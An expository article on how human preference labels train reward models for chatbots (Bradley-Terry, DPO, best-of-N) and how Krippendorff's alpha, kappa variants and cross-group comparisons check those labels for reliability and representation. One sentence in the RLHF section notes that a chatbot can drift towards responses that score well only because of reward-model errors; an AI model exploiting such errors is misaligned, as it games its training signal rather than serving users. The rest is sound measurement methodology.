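# Krippendorff's alpha and rater background as checks on the human preference data behind reward models

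## How human preferences become a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an AI response and returns a single number for how good the response is. Chatbot companies train reward models on people's choices between responses, then use the scores to train the chatbot or to select among its outputs. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is now the usual way to fit large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to what people want.

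Raters choose between responses, and each recorded choice is a preference label. The labels can reflect raters' mistakes and their guesses when two responses seem equally good. They can also reflect raters' language, nationality, religion or lack of one, and opinions about what a considerate answer sounds like. Researchers who study how people label text for emotion or offensiveness have two ways to check labels. They can measure agreement with a coefficient, of which Krippendorff's alpha is the most general. Alpha equals 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. They can also compare labels across raters' countries and demographic groups. How much these checks help with preference labels depends on what happens to a label after the rater gives it.

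### From a choice to a score

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her mother died last week and she cannot sleep. The chatbot produces two replies. Reply A contains a short prayer and the assurance that her mother is with God. Reply B has no religious content. It explains how grief disturbs sleep and suggests keeping regular sleeping hours and calling a friend. A rater reads the prompt and both replies and picks A.

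Raters record their preferences on different scales. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no tie, which Anthropic used in its early work on its chatbot Claude. Developers usually discard these gradations before training. Each record that reaches the reward model contains the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply, but not who made the choice or why.

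Some developers collect many comparisons at once. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had raters rank four to nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, so one rater's view of one prompt could enter the data as 36 comparisons.

To get from such records to scores, a developer needs an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The usual one goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. Every item has a hidden strength, a positive number, and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Neural networks naturally output scores that may be negative, so developers write each strength as the exponential of a score r. Dividing top and bottom by the exponential of r(A) then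 gives the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two replies have equal scores, the formula gives a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten to both scores changes none of these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap. In *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". One of its simplifications is that the score r(A) depends on the reply and not on the rater, so when raters split over a pair, the fitted scores can reflect the split only as a small gap.

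The reward model itself is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Before training, its scores carry little information about the raters' choices. For each comparison, the developer computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice. If the two replies to the mourner have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. If A, the reply the rater chose, scores 2 points higher, the loss falls to 0.13; if B scores 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over the dataset, which in the InstructGPT work covered about 33,000 prompts. Because the same weights score every response, the rater's choice of A also very slightly changes the scores of replies to other mourners, and perhaps of religious language in quite different conversations.

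### What developers do with the score

In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score that grows as the chatbot's output probabilities move away from those of the model they started with. Without a restraint like this, the chatbot can drift towards responses that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

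A simpler use is best-of-N sampling. The chatbot writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Developers can also fine-tune the chatbot on the top-scoring responses, a method called rejection sampling. Selecting the top score makes small gaps matter more than the formula might suggest. If reply A scores 0.1 higher than reply B, the formula implies that people would choose A about 52% of the time, but best-of-N sampling always selects A when those are the only two candidates.

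*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that applies the same Bradley-Terry formula to the same labels without a separate reward model. It scores a response by dividing the response's probability under the model in training by its probability under the starting model, then multiplying the logarithm of that ratio by a constant. Training on this score raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, so any bias in the labels directly affects the chatbot.

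### Reliability, validity and representation

Preference labels can be good or bad in three separate ways. Reliability is whether the same raters, or others recruited in the same way, would give the same labels again. Validity is whether the labels measure the quality the developer meant to measure. Representation is about whose judgements the labels record, and whether those people can stand in for the population the chatbot will serve.

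The two replies to the bereaved user show how these can differ. Suppose a developer recruits 100 raters from a devout region and 100 from a secular one. Ninety of the devout raters choose the prayer, and 90 of the secular raters choose the advice. All 200 understand that the developer wants the more consoling reply, and all give the same answer when asked again a month later.

If the developer had hired only the secular group, two raters picked at random would agree 82% of the time. The labels would be fairly reliable and a valid record of what consoles those raters. But if the chatbot also has devout users, the labels would not represent them, and the developer could not tell this from the agreement figure. Hiring both groups makes the panel much more representative, but a devout and a secular rater agree only 18% of the time, so agreement over the whole panel drops to about half, the rate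 expected from coin flips. A coefficient that corrects for chance would be near zero, even though no rater was careless or confused.

Preference labels can be invalid even when raters agree almost perfectly. Suppose the instructions ask for the more "helpful" reply, and the developer means the more consoling one, but raters of different backgrounds all take the word to mean "informative". Nearly all of them choose a reply that gives advice about sleep over one that offers consolation, and the reward model learns to favor information where the developer wanted consolation. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use the same ambiguity in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* to argue that repeating a question cannot expose the fault, since a rater who always reads the word one way will always answer the same way. They recommend interviewing raters about how they understood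 the criteria, or testing statistically whether items function differently across groups.

Their argument also makes the split between devout and secular raters harder to interpret. The groups might disagree because they find different things consoling, or because one took "helpful" to mean supportive and the other took it to mean informative. The preference labels could be identical in both cases. Better instructions would fix a misreading, but if the groups really do find different things consoling, the developer has to decide whose preference the chatbot should follow, and with which users.

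For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. These raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate set of raters, who had produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first set. The team also divided its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6% accuracy.

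That is decent evidence that the reward models had learned more than the habits of particular individuals. It is much weaker evidence that the raters were representative, because the extra raters came through the same vendors as the original ones. The hiring procedure may even have made the raters less representative, because one criterion was agreement with OpenAI's researchers on a labelling task. Such screening can raise agreement while narrowing the range of outlooks. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to a specific group of people, mostly their raters and themselves. They also reported that most comparisons had only one rater because of cost. Agreement can be measured only on items that several raters judged, so no coefficient could be computed for most of that training data.

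Larger pools do not automatically solve the problem. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dataset built by more than 13,000 volunteers in 35 languages; 89.1% of them identified as male, and their median age was 26. How contributors are recruited matters more here than how many there are. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) likens building a preference dataset to running a survey, and recommends defining the target population first, then recruiting to quotas within it, as survey researchers do. Some projects have moved in this direction. Meta's Community Alignment dataset, for example, drew its 15,000 participants from five countries through the polling company YouGov.

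### Who labels now

In much of the preference labelling done in 2025 and 2026, a language model picks the better of two replies instead of a human rater. The developer gives the model the prompt, both replies and some criteria. Lambert reports in *Lecture 7* that this became the default after some early debate. Price is an obvious reason, since a human preference label costs roughly $1 to $10 or more and a machine label costs less than one cent.

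Machine labels are also very reproducible. *TaP* (2025), which presents a framework for generating preference data automatically, found that on 300 sampled comparisons, human raters agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time and language models more than 90%. Language models are more reliable by this measure, but they often learn from similar text and from one another's outputs, so their agreement may partly reflect a common origin. The agreement rate also doesn't show whose judgements the labels represent. *Reflections and New Directions* argues that with machine labelling, the judging model and whoever writes its prompt make the decision instead of the people who contribute data.

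Humans and machines often share the work. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a family of open reward models, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs, mainly from public datasets, and kept 26 million. Human raters verified a small "gold" set. Language models then judged more pairs after being shown similar gold examples. In the last and largest stage, reward models and language models filtered the pairs without human involvement. In a test on one round of the process, filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by humans raised it by 2.3 points.

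That contrast needs caution, because the human raters followed a strict protocol and could use search engines, code execution and AI assistants. In a separate test, raters who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points, while raters with the full protocol improved it by 3.2, so careful checking seems to account for most of the benefit. The filtering can also affect whose preferences the data represent. Liu and colleagues discarded many pairs whose labels conflicted with their reward models or language-model judges, and an experimental version that also trained on discarded pairs with the labels reversed scored higher still. Reversing a label that favours a wrong answer in mathematics corrects an error, but reversing a label on the two replies to the mourner could turn one group's preference into its opposite.

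Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from early debates over machine labelling that human data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic data has little noise but more bias. This is plausible for careless errors, but it understates the bias that a narrow pool of raters can introduce. Forty people with a shared outlook can bias a dataset as consistently as one language model can.

Human labels remain valuable. According to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and later research on mixing human and machine labels favours sending the hard comparisons to people and most of the rest to machines. Ghafouri and colleagues add that some judgements have no answer to check against. A program can verify a proof or run code, but people disagree about how to speak to someone whose mother has just died. A language model that judges such cases may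 have learned its standards from earlier human labels, including their faults.

Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, and that the mix of human and machine labels behind the latest models is unknown. Developers themselves, however, can have several raters judge the same items and ask raters where they live, what languages they speak and what they believe, before spending anything on training. Can they use an agreement coefficient and that background data to predict whether a set of preference labels will distort the reward model?

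## How Krippendorff's alpha is calculated and read

Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, developed alpha for content analysis, in which researchers sort news stories, speeches and other texts into categories. They want to know whether other people following the same instructions would sort the texts the same way. A developer can ask the same about preference labels, but the value of alpha depends heavily on details that are seldom reported with it, such as how the analyst treated ties and what "A" and "B" stood for.

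### Why percent agreement misleads

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Some of that agreement is due to chance, and how much depends on the number of labels and how often raters use each one. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of two people labelling utterances in a dialogue. If both label at random, they agree on half the utterances when there are two equally likely labels and on a third when there are three. If both choose at random but use one of two labels 95% of the time, they agree on 90.5% of utterances (0.95² + 0.05²), so a reported agreement of 90% would look high but be slightly worse than chance.

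*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a smaller example, in which two observers mark ten items as 0 or 1 and agree on six. Because 14 of their 20 marks are zeros, they would agree on about 56% of items by chance, so alpha is only 0.095.

Percent agreement also has no value that marks the absence of reliability. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) points out that 0% means disagreement on every item, which raters working independently would hardly ever produce. Worthless labels score well above zero, and a reader can't tell how far above without knowing how often raters used each label.

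### The formula and a worked example

Krippendorff defines alpha from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do/De

Do, the observed disagreement, is the average distance between labels that different raters gave to the same item. De, the expected disagreement, is the average distance between two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. When the labels are plain categories, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, so Do and De are proportions of mismatches. If raters never disagree, Do is 0 and alpha is 1. If the labels have nothing to do with the items, labels for the same item differ as often as labels for different items, and alpha is 0. Alpha falls below 0 when raters disagree more than they would by chance, which in a large dataset usually means some of them are applying opposite standards.

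Suppose three raters judge four pairs of responses, and rater 3 skips the third pair.

| Comparison | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | B | A |
| 3 | B | B | (missing) |
| 4 | B | A | B |

The next step is to count the pairs of labels within each comparison and enter them in a table called a coincidence matrix. Every pair is entered twice, once in each order, so a comparison with m labels yields m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Each ordered pair has a weight of 1/(m − 1) so that every label counts once. Comparisons with two and three labels therefore add 2 and 3 to the table's total.

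Comparison 1 has six A–A pairs, each weighted one half, so it adds 3 to the A–A cell. Comparison 2 has two A–A pairs, two A–B pairs and two B–A pairs, and adds 1 to each of those cells. Comparison 3 has two B–B pairs, each weighted 1, so it adds 2 to the B–B cell. Comparison 4 adds 1 to each of the B–B, A–B and B–A cells.

| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **B** | 2 | 3 | 5 |
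| **Total** | 6 | 5 | 11 |

The mismatches are off the diagonal, so Do = (2 + 2)/11 = 4/11, and raw agreement is 7/11, or 64%. De is the probability that two of the 11 labels, drawn at random without replacement, are different: (6 × 5 + 5 × 6)/(11 × 10) = 6/11. Alpha is therefore 1 − (4/11)/(6/11) = 0.33, meaning that the raters disagreed a third less than expected by chance.

The 64% depends on the weights. Counting each of the ten pairs of raters equally would give 60%, and averaging the four comparisons equally would give 67%. All three figures would be the same if every comparison had the same number of labels.

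When a rater skips a comparison, alpha still uses the other labels, so comparison 3 contributes the two it has. An item with only one label has nothing to be compared with, so it does not count toward either Do or De. In preference datasets where most comparisons have a single rater, alpha therefore describes only the comparisons that more than one rater judged. Hayes and Krippendorff require these to be at least roughly a random sample of the data. A developer who sends only the difficult comparisons to a second rater will get an alpha that is too low for the dataset as a whole. Hayes and Krippendorff also require raters to work independently under the same instructions, so labels that raters settled by discussion cannot be used to calculate alpha.

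### Distances between labels

Alpha can account for how far apart two labels are. The nominal distance used above counts every mismatch as 1. The interval distance, which suits numerical scores, is the squared difference between them, so a mismatch between 1 and 2 counts as 1 and a mismatch between 1 and 3 counts as 4.

The ordinal distance is for ranks, where second place is better than third by an unknown amount. To find the distance between two ranks, the analyst adds up all the labels at the ranks in between and half of the labels at the two ranks themselves, then squares the sum. In one of Krippendorff's examples, raters used rank 1 nine times, rank 2 thirteen times and rank 3 ten times, so the distance from rank 1 to rank 3 is (4.5 + 13 + 5)², or about 506. Ranks that raters seldom use end up close together. The overall scale of the distances doesn't affect alpha, because the same distances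 enter both Do and De.

The choice of distance can change alpha a lot. Hayes and Krippendorff had five observers read 40 newspaper articles about an election and rate how each article portrayed the challenger, from 0 (sure loser) to 3 (likely winner). Alpha was higher with the ordinal distance (0.76) than with the nominal distance (0.48) because most disagreements were only one step apart.

Artstein and Poesio note that the formula works with any distance that is zero for identical labels. They warn that where no distance is obviously right, several defensible ones will produce different alphas from the same labels. Software makes it easy to try them. The R package *krippendorffsalpha*, for example, accepts user-defined distances. An analyst should therefore choose the distance before seeing the results.

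### Scott's pi, Fleiss's kappa and Cohen's kappa

Three other coefficients are close relatives of alpha. They start from agreement and divide the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that raters could have achieved beyond chance:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Scott's pi, Fleiss's kappa and Cohen's kappa differ in how they estimate expected agreement. Scott's pi (1955) pools the labels of two raters and uses the overall share of each label. Fleiss's kappa (1971) does the same for more than two raters, so it generalises pi, despite its name. Cohen's kappa (1960) keeps the two raters separate and multiplies one rater's share of each label by the other's.

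| Coefficient | Raters | Shares used for chance | Missing labels | Distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott's pi | two | pooled | no | match or mismatch |
| Fleiss's kappa | two or more | pooled | no | match or mismatch |
| Cohen's kappa | two | separate | no | match or mismatch (a weighted version exists) |
| Krippendorff's alpha | two or more | pooled | yes | any |

With the nominal distance, alpha differs from pi and Fleiss's kappa only by a correction for small samples. In the example above, putting the first label back before drawing the second would have made De 60/121 and lowered the coefficient from 0.33 to 0.27. With thousands of labels, the difference is negligible.

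Calculating expected agreement from pooled rather than separate shares can change the result substantially. Suppose a devout rater and a secular rater each judge many pairs consisting of a prayer and some practical advice. The devout rater chooses the prayer 90% of the time and the secular rater 10% of the time, with no other pattern in their choices. They agree on 18% of pairs. Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own shares, so expected agreement is also 18% and kappa is 0. Alpha uses the pooled labels, which are evenly split, so expected agreement is 50% and alpha is −0.64.

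Hayes and Krippendorff reject kappa for this reason. A consistent difference between raters is evidence that the labels are unreliable, but kappa treats part of it as disagreement expected by chance. Artstein and Poesio are less critical of kappa. They compare the raters to two stock analysts, one who mostly recommends buying and one who mostly recommends selling. The two will seldom agree, but when they do, their advice deserves more trust than the same advice from two analysts who think alike. For most datasets, however, Artstein and Poesio recommend pooled coefficients, because one rater labels each item and a different rater drawn from the pool would have given different labels. Preference datasets usually have this structure, so pooled shares are the better choice. Separate shares are useful for comparing two groups of raters who may use the labels at different rates.

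The coefficients are often close in ordinary data. Artstein and Poesio calculate a pi of 0.341 and a kappa of 0.348 for 100 utterances on which two coders agreed 70% of the time.

### How high alpha should be

The best-known cut-offs come from a 1980 textbook, in which Krippendorff proposed that content analysts rely on data with an alpha above 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.67 and 0.8. Jean Carletta brought the rule to computational linguistics in 1996, and researchers there have aimed for these numbers ever since. Artstein and Poesio recall that Krippendorff proposed the lower boundary very cautiously, and that by 2004 he considered even 0.800 "a pretty low standard".

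Landis and Koch published a more lenient scale in 1977, which became the usual convention in medical diagnosis. It classes values up to 0.20 as slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 as fair, 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial and anything higher as almost perfect. An alpha of 0.65 is "substantial" on this scale but too low for even a tentative conclusion on the stricter one. Neither set of boundaries is based on the mathematics or on any measurement of what goes wrong when agreement falls below them.

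Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, argue that fixed thresholds suit a kind of research that is now rare, in which two graduate students labelled a balanced set of texts using detailed guidelines. Developers now often collect labels from large, culturally mixed crowds, on ambiguous questions where some labels are much rarer than others. Wong and colleagues cite coefficients of 0.2 to 0.4 for judgements of toxicity in online discussions, and typically 0.3 to 0.5 for evaluations of user satisfaction or preference. A threshold of 0.6 would rule out nearly all such data. They suggest repeating the labelling with another group of raters and using the results as a benchmark.

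An alpha threshold also gives developers a reason to hire people who think alike. Krippendorff forbids this in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*. He asks for enough raters to cover the diversity of the people who will depend on the data, and warns that choosing close acquaintances as raters produces deceptively high agreement.

It is also doubtful that a threshold for content analysis should apply to machine learning data. In simulations by Reidsma and Carletta (2008), a learning algorithm did well with very noisy labels when the disagreements followed no pattern it could learn, and badly with highly reproducible labels when the disagreements did follow such a pattern. Artstein and Poesio accept the result but reply that agreement studies have a different purpose, because someone still has to show that a pattern the model learns successfully means something. Both points apply to reward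 models, so neither a high nor a low alpha settles whether the training data is good.

### When one label is rare

The most persistent objection to alpha and the kappas is that they can be very low when raters agree on nearly everything. Suppose two raters check 1,000 chatbot replies for dangerous advice. Both mark the same 10 replies as dangerous, each marks another 20 that the other considers safe, and both mark the remaining 950 as safe. They agree on 96% of the replies. But only 3% of all labels are "dangerous", so De is about 0.058, Do is 0.04 and alpha is 0.31. If the two labels had been equally common, alpha would have been 0.92 at the same rate of agreement.

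*Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports that critics call this the kappa paradox and that complaints about it have multiplied since 2013. It also cites a comparison in which 20 agreement indices gave significantly different results on the same datasets.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative, AC1, in 2008. Gwet assumes that raters guess on only some items, and treats an uneven split between labels as a sign that they seldom guess. For two labels, chance agreement in AC1 is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of one label. With an even split this is one half, as in pi. As one label becomes rare, it falls towards zero, whereas chance agreement in pi rises towards one. For the 1,000 replies, AC1 is 0.96. AgreeStat, the website for Gwet's software, recommends AC1 partly because kappa can be unstable, since some patterns of ratings by two raters give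 it a standard error above 0.3 however many items they judge.

Artstein and Poesio think the low value is justified. When a label is rare, alpha is close to the share of one rater's uses of it that the other confirms. Here each rater marked 30 replies as dangerous and the other confirmed 10 of them, or one third, which matters to anyone trying to find dangerous replies. AC1 can be high even for raters who pay no attention. If each had marked a random 3% of replies as dangerous, they would have agreed on about 94% of all replies, and AC1 would have been 0.94 while alpha was 0.

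Krippendorff replies to the critics that labels with little variation contain little information about whether raters can tell items apart, so alpha should be low. He has proposed measures of that information to accompany alpha, comparable to the power of a statistical test. When all labels are identical, Do and De are both zero, and *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha* (Krippendorff, 2006) sets alpha to 0 by definition. Two raters who correctly find nothing dangerous in 1,000 harmless replies would therefore get an alpha of 0, which seems harsh, but they could have produced the same labels without reading the replies.

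The practical remedy for a rare label is to collect more examples of it. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for a text-analysis program, gives the rule of thumb that the sample should be large enough for each label to produce five agreements by chance. That takes 20 items if two labels are equally common, but more than 5,500 if raters use one of them only 3% of the time.

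### How precise an alpha is

An alpha calculated from a few hundred comparisons is an estimate, and a different few hundred would give a somewhat different value. Because alpha's sampling distribution has no known formula, Krippendorff uses bootstrapping, drawing new samples from the existing data and recalculating alpha each time. His method draws pairs of labels at random from the observed pairs, adds up their disagreement and divides by the original De, which he holds fixed because it is usually more stable. He suggests 20,000 repetitions. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval, and the share of results below a chosen minimum is the risk that the data fall short of that minimum.

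For the ratings of the 40 newspaper articles, Hayes and Krippendorff found an ordinal alpha of 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The risk that the true value was below 0.70 was about 1%, and the risk that it was below 0.80 was 95%. These figures are more informative than a test of whether alpha exceeds zero, because raters can agree more than they would by chance and still produce useless labels.

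The method has limits that matter for preference data, where most comparisons have few raters. In a 2016 message to an R mailing list, Krippendorff acknowledged that the earlier version produced an odd distribution when data were very sparse, and announced a corrected one. The method also draws individual pairs as if they were independent, although pairs from the same comparison share its difficulty. The usual alternative is to draw whole comparisons. A package listed on R-universe, a repository of statistical software, offers both an ordinary bootstrap and Krippendorff's. Drawing whole comparisons from the four in the worked example gives a 95% interval from about −0.26 to 1, so the example's alpha of 0.33 is almost meaningless as an estimate.

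The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses all come from one judgement and one prompt. An analyst who resamples the pairs separately will get a bootstrap interval that is much too narrow, and should resample whole prompts instead. The interval accounts for the choice of raters only if the analyst resamples raters too. Even then, it describes only the pool that the developer recruited from.

### What "A" and "B" stand for

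In most labelling tasks the labels have fixed meanings, so "dangerous" means the same thing for every reply. In a comparison, "A" is only a name for one of two responses, and the analyst could swap the names in any comparison without changing what anyone preferred. The swap doesn't affect whether two raters agree, but it changes how common each label is, and therefore the expected disagreement, De.

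If the analyst assigns the names at random, each will account for about half of the choices. De is then about 0.5, and the formula reduces to

alpha ≈ 2 × agreement − 1

Agreement of 75% gives an alpha of 0.50. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's raters would give about 0.45, assuming two-way choices without ties. Raters must agree on 83% of comparisons to reach Krippendorff's 0.667 threshold and on 90% to reach 0.800. In a large dataset, these are also the highest alphas possible for each level of agreement below 100%, because De for two labels is greatest when they are equally common. With random names and no ties, alpha is percent agreement rescaled so that 0 means chance.

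Now suppose that in every comparison a strong model wrote one response and a weak model wrote the other, and the analyst records which model won. Raters choose the strong model's response 80% of the time and still agree on 75% of comparisons. De is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so alpha is 1 − 0.25/0.32 = 0.22, compared with 0.50 for the same choices recorded under random names.

Both figures are correct. The 0.50 compares the raters with people who toss a coin, while the 0.22 compares them with people who know that one model is better and choose its responses 80% of the time without reading them. Such people would agree on 68% of comparisons. The lower figure reflects poor agreement on the exceptions. When one rater prefers the weak model's response, the other does so only 37.5% of the time. The 0.22 may be more relevant for a reward model that will be used in best-of-N sampling, where one chatbot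 writes all the candidates, so there is no weak model to spot. A developer could also measure agreement on pairs of responses from the same chatbot.

Alpha can depend heavily on how the responses are named. If every rater always chooses the longer response, alpha is 1 under random names. If the analyst names the responses "longer" and "shorter" instead, all the labels are identical and alpha is 0 by definition. A high alpha under random names can therefore reflect a crude bias that all the raters share. Naming the responses by length would reveal this bias, though mostly through the count of how often the longer response won.

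Naming the two responses "A" and "B" at random also removes most of the difference between alpha and Cohen's kappa, because the devout and the secular rater would each choose "A" about half the time. Both coefficients would be about −0.64.

Alpha also depends on whether "A" refers to a response or to a position on the screen. Suppose careless raters always click the left-hand response. If they all see the responses in the same order and the analyst assigns the names "A" and "B" to the responses at random, they agree perfectly and alpha is 1. If the software shuffles the order separately for each rater and the analyst records which response each one chose, they agree about half the time and alpha is near 0, as it should be.

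### Ties and strength of preference

Many comparison tasks let raters declare a tie, and the analyst must decide how far a tie is from a choice. Suppose two raters judge 100 comparisons. They both choose A in 30, both choose B in 30 and both declare a tie in 10. In 24 comparisons one of them chooses a response and the other declares a tie, with A and B equally represented. In the remaining 6 they choose opposite responses. These are the results if a full reversal counts as 1:

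| Treatment of ties | Do | De | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third category, as far from A and B as they are from each other | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Halfway between A and B | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Halfway, with squared (interval) distances | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Missing labels | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Artstein and Poesio use the halfway distance for a category that lies between two others. The interval distance squares the difference, so a tie is only a quarter as far from A as B is. Treating ties as missing raises alpha above 0.8, but it ignores 34 of the 100 comparisons, including every one where one rater had a preference and the other had none.

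The best way to treat ties in alpha depends on how they are used in training. If the developer discards them, alpha calculated without ties measures agreement on the labels used to train the reward model, and the developer should report how many comparisons were lost. If ties stay in the training data as evidence that two responses are about equally good, it is more sensible to count a tie as halfway between A and B. Treating ties as a separate third category is hard to defend for preferences, because a tie is closer to a choice of A than a choice of B is.

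Scales for strength of preference raise the same problem in a different form. On an eight-point scale with no tie, a rater might use 1 to 4 for degrees of preference for A and 5 to 8 for degrees of preference for B. The interval distance squares the difference between scores, so it is 1 for scores of 4 and 5 and 9 for scores of 1 and 4. But the raters who gave 4 and 5 chose different responses, while those who gave 1 and 4 both chose A. Developers usually reduce each score to a chosen and a rejected response, which removes the larger disagreement from the training data and turns the smaller one into a direct contradiction.

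The ordinal distance doesn't solve this, because if raters avoid the middle of the scale, few labels lie at 4 and 5, and the distance between those two scores shrinks further. An analyst whose data will end up as two-way choices should convert the scores to those choices first and then calculate a nominal alpha. If the training method uses the strength of preference, the analyst can define a distance that grows with the gap between scores and adds a fixed amount whenever two raters fall on opposite sides of the middle.

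## How agreement within and between groups of raters is compared

An alpha calculated for a whole pool of raters measures how much they disagree, but not whether the disagreement is related to their backgrounds. To find that out, a developer has to compare agreement among raters who share a background with agreement between raters from different backgrounds, or fit a statistical model that estimates how each group tends to rate responses.

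### Why one alpha for the whole pool is not enough

Suppose a large pool of raters is half devout and half secular, and every rater judges the same pairs of responses. The labels "A" and "B" are assigned at random, so expected disagreement is 0.5. Each group is unanimous on every pair, but the two groups make opposite choices on 40% of pairs. Two raters picked at random belong to different groups half the time, so they disagree on 20% of pairs on average, and the pooled alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. Alpha is 1 within each group and 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2 between the groups.

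Now suppose all the raters want the same thing, but each picks the wrong response by mistake 11.3% of the time. Two raters disagree when exactly one of them makes a mistake, which happens 2 × 0.113 × 0.887 = 20% of the time. The pooled alpha is again 0.6, but this time agreement within and between the groups is also 0.6.

| Pool of raters | Pooled alpha | Within-group | Cross-group |
|---|---|---|---|
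| Two equal groups, each unanimous, opposed on 40% of pairs | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Every rater errs at random 11.3% of the time | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Opposed groups as in the first row, but one is only 10% of the pool | 0.86 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| All raters from one unanimous group | 1.0 | 1.0 | unknown |

If secular raters make up 10% of the pool, two random raters belong to different groups 18% of the time, and the pooled alpha rises to 0.86. This is above Krippendorff's threshold of 0.8, even though a majority vote would go against the secular raters on 40% of response pairs. Alpha rises to 1 if the developer hires no secular raters.

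More labels may not help if the developer has no record of who gave them. With two or three anonymous labels per pair, opposed groups and random slips produce the same mix of unanimous and split votes. More labels per pair would distinguish these two cases, because opposed groups produce even splits on some pairs and unanimous votes on many others, while random slips produce a few dissenting votes on almost every pair. But no number of anonymous labels can distinguish two opposed groups of equal size from a third case, in which 40% of the pairs are so close that everyone guesses.

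The developer also has to record the background trait that divides the raters. If that trait is religious devotion, and half the men and half the women are devout, comparing men with women gives an agreement of 0.6 both within and between the groups, so the disagreement looks random.

### Cross-kappa

Wong and colleagues, who proposed repeating a labelling task with another group of raters as a benchmark, also introduced a coefficient for comparing the two sets of labels. They call it cross-kappa:

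cross-kappa = 1 − do/de

The observed disagreement, d_o, is the average distance between a label from one group and a label from the other for the same item. If three devout and four secular raters judge a pair of responses, that pair contributes 12 comparisons. The expected disagreement, d_e, is the average distance over all pairs of labels with one from each group, whichever items they belong to. When items have different numbers of labels, the formula first averages within each item and then gives more weight to items with more labels.

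Cross-kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each group uses each label, just as Cohen's kappa does for each rater. The two coefficients are equal when each group supplies one label per item.

On its own, a low cross-kappa is ambiguous. Suppose the devout and secular groups want different responses on 20% of pairs, and each rater also slips 10% of the time. Two raters from the same group disagree on 18% of pairs, so within-group agreement is 0.64. Two raters from different groups disagree on 30.8% of pairs, so cross-kappa is 0.38. Part of that low figure comes from the slips and part from the difference between the groups. The normalised form removes the first part:

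normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(agreement within X × agreement within Y)

The normalised value here is 0.38/0.64 = 0.6. With balanced two-way choices and equal error rates throughout, this means that the groups' majorities oppose each other on (1 − 0.6)/2 = 20% of pairs, the figure the example started with. If the groups differed only through random errors, the normalised value would be 1.

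This adapts a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. If luck plays a large part in two exams, students' marks on them will correlate weakly even when both exams test the same ability. Spearman divided the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the exams' reliabilities to estimate what it would have been without luck. The correction can be applied to agreement between raters because Cohen's kappa equals an ordinary correlation when there are two labels and both raters use them at the same rates. Wong and colleagues calculated both measures for 31 emotion labels and three pairs of cities, and the two sets of results correlated at 0.99.

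The normalised value therefore estimates how closely the groups' average judgements match, and it can be high even when raters disagree systematically. Suppose two countries each have equal numbers of devout and secular raters, opposed on 40% of pairs as before. Agreement is 0.6 both within and between the countries, so the normalised value is a perfect 1, even though devout and secular raters disagree in both.

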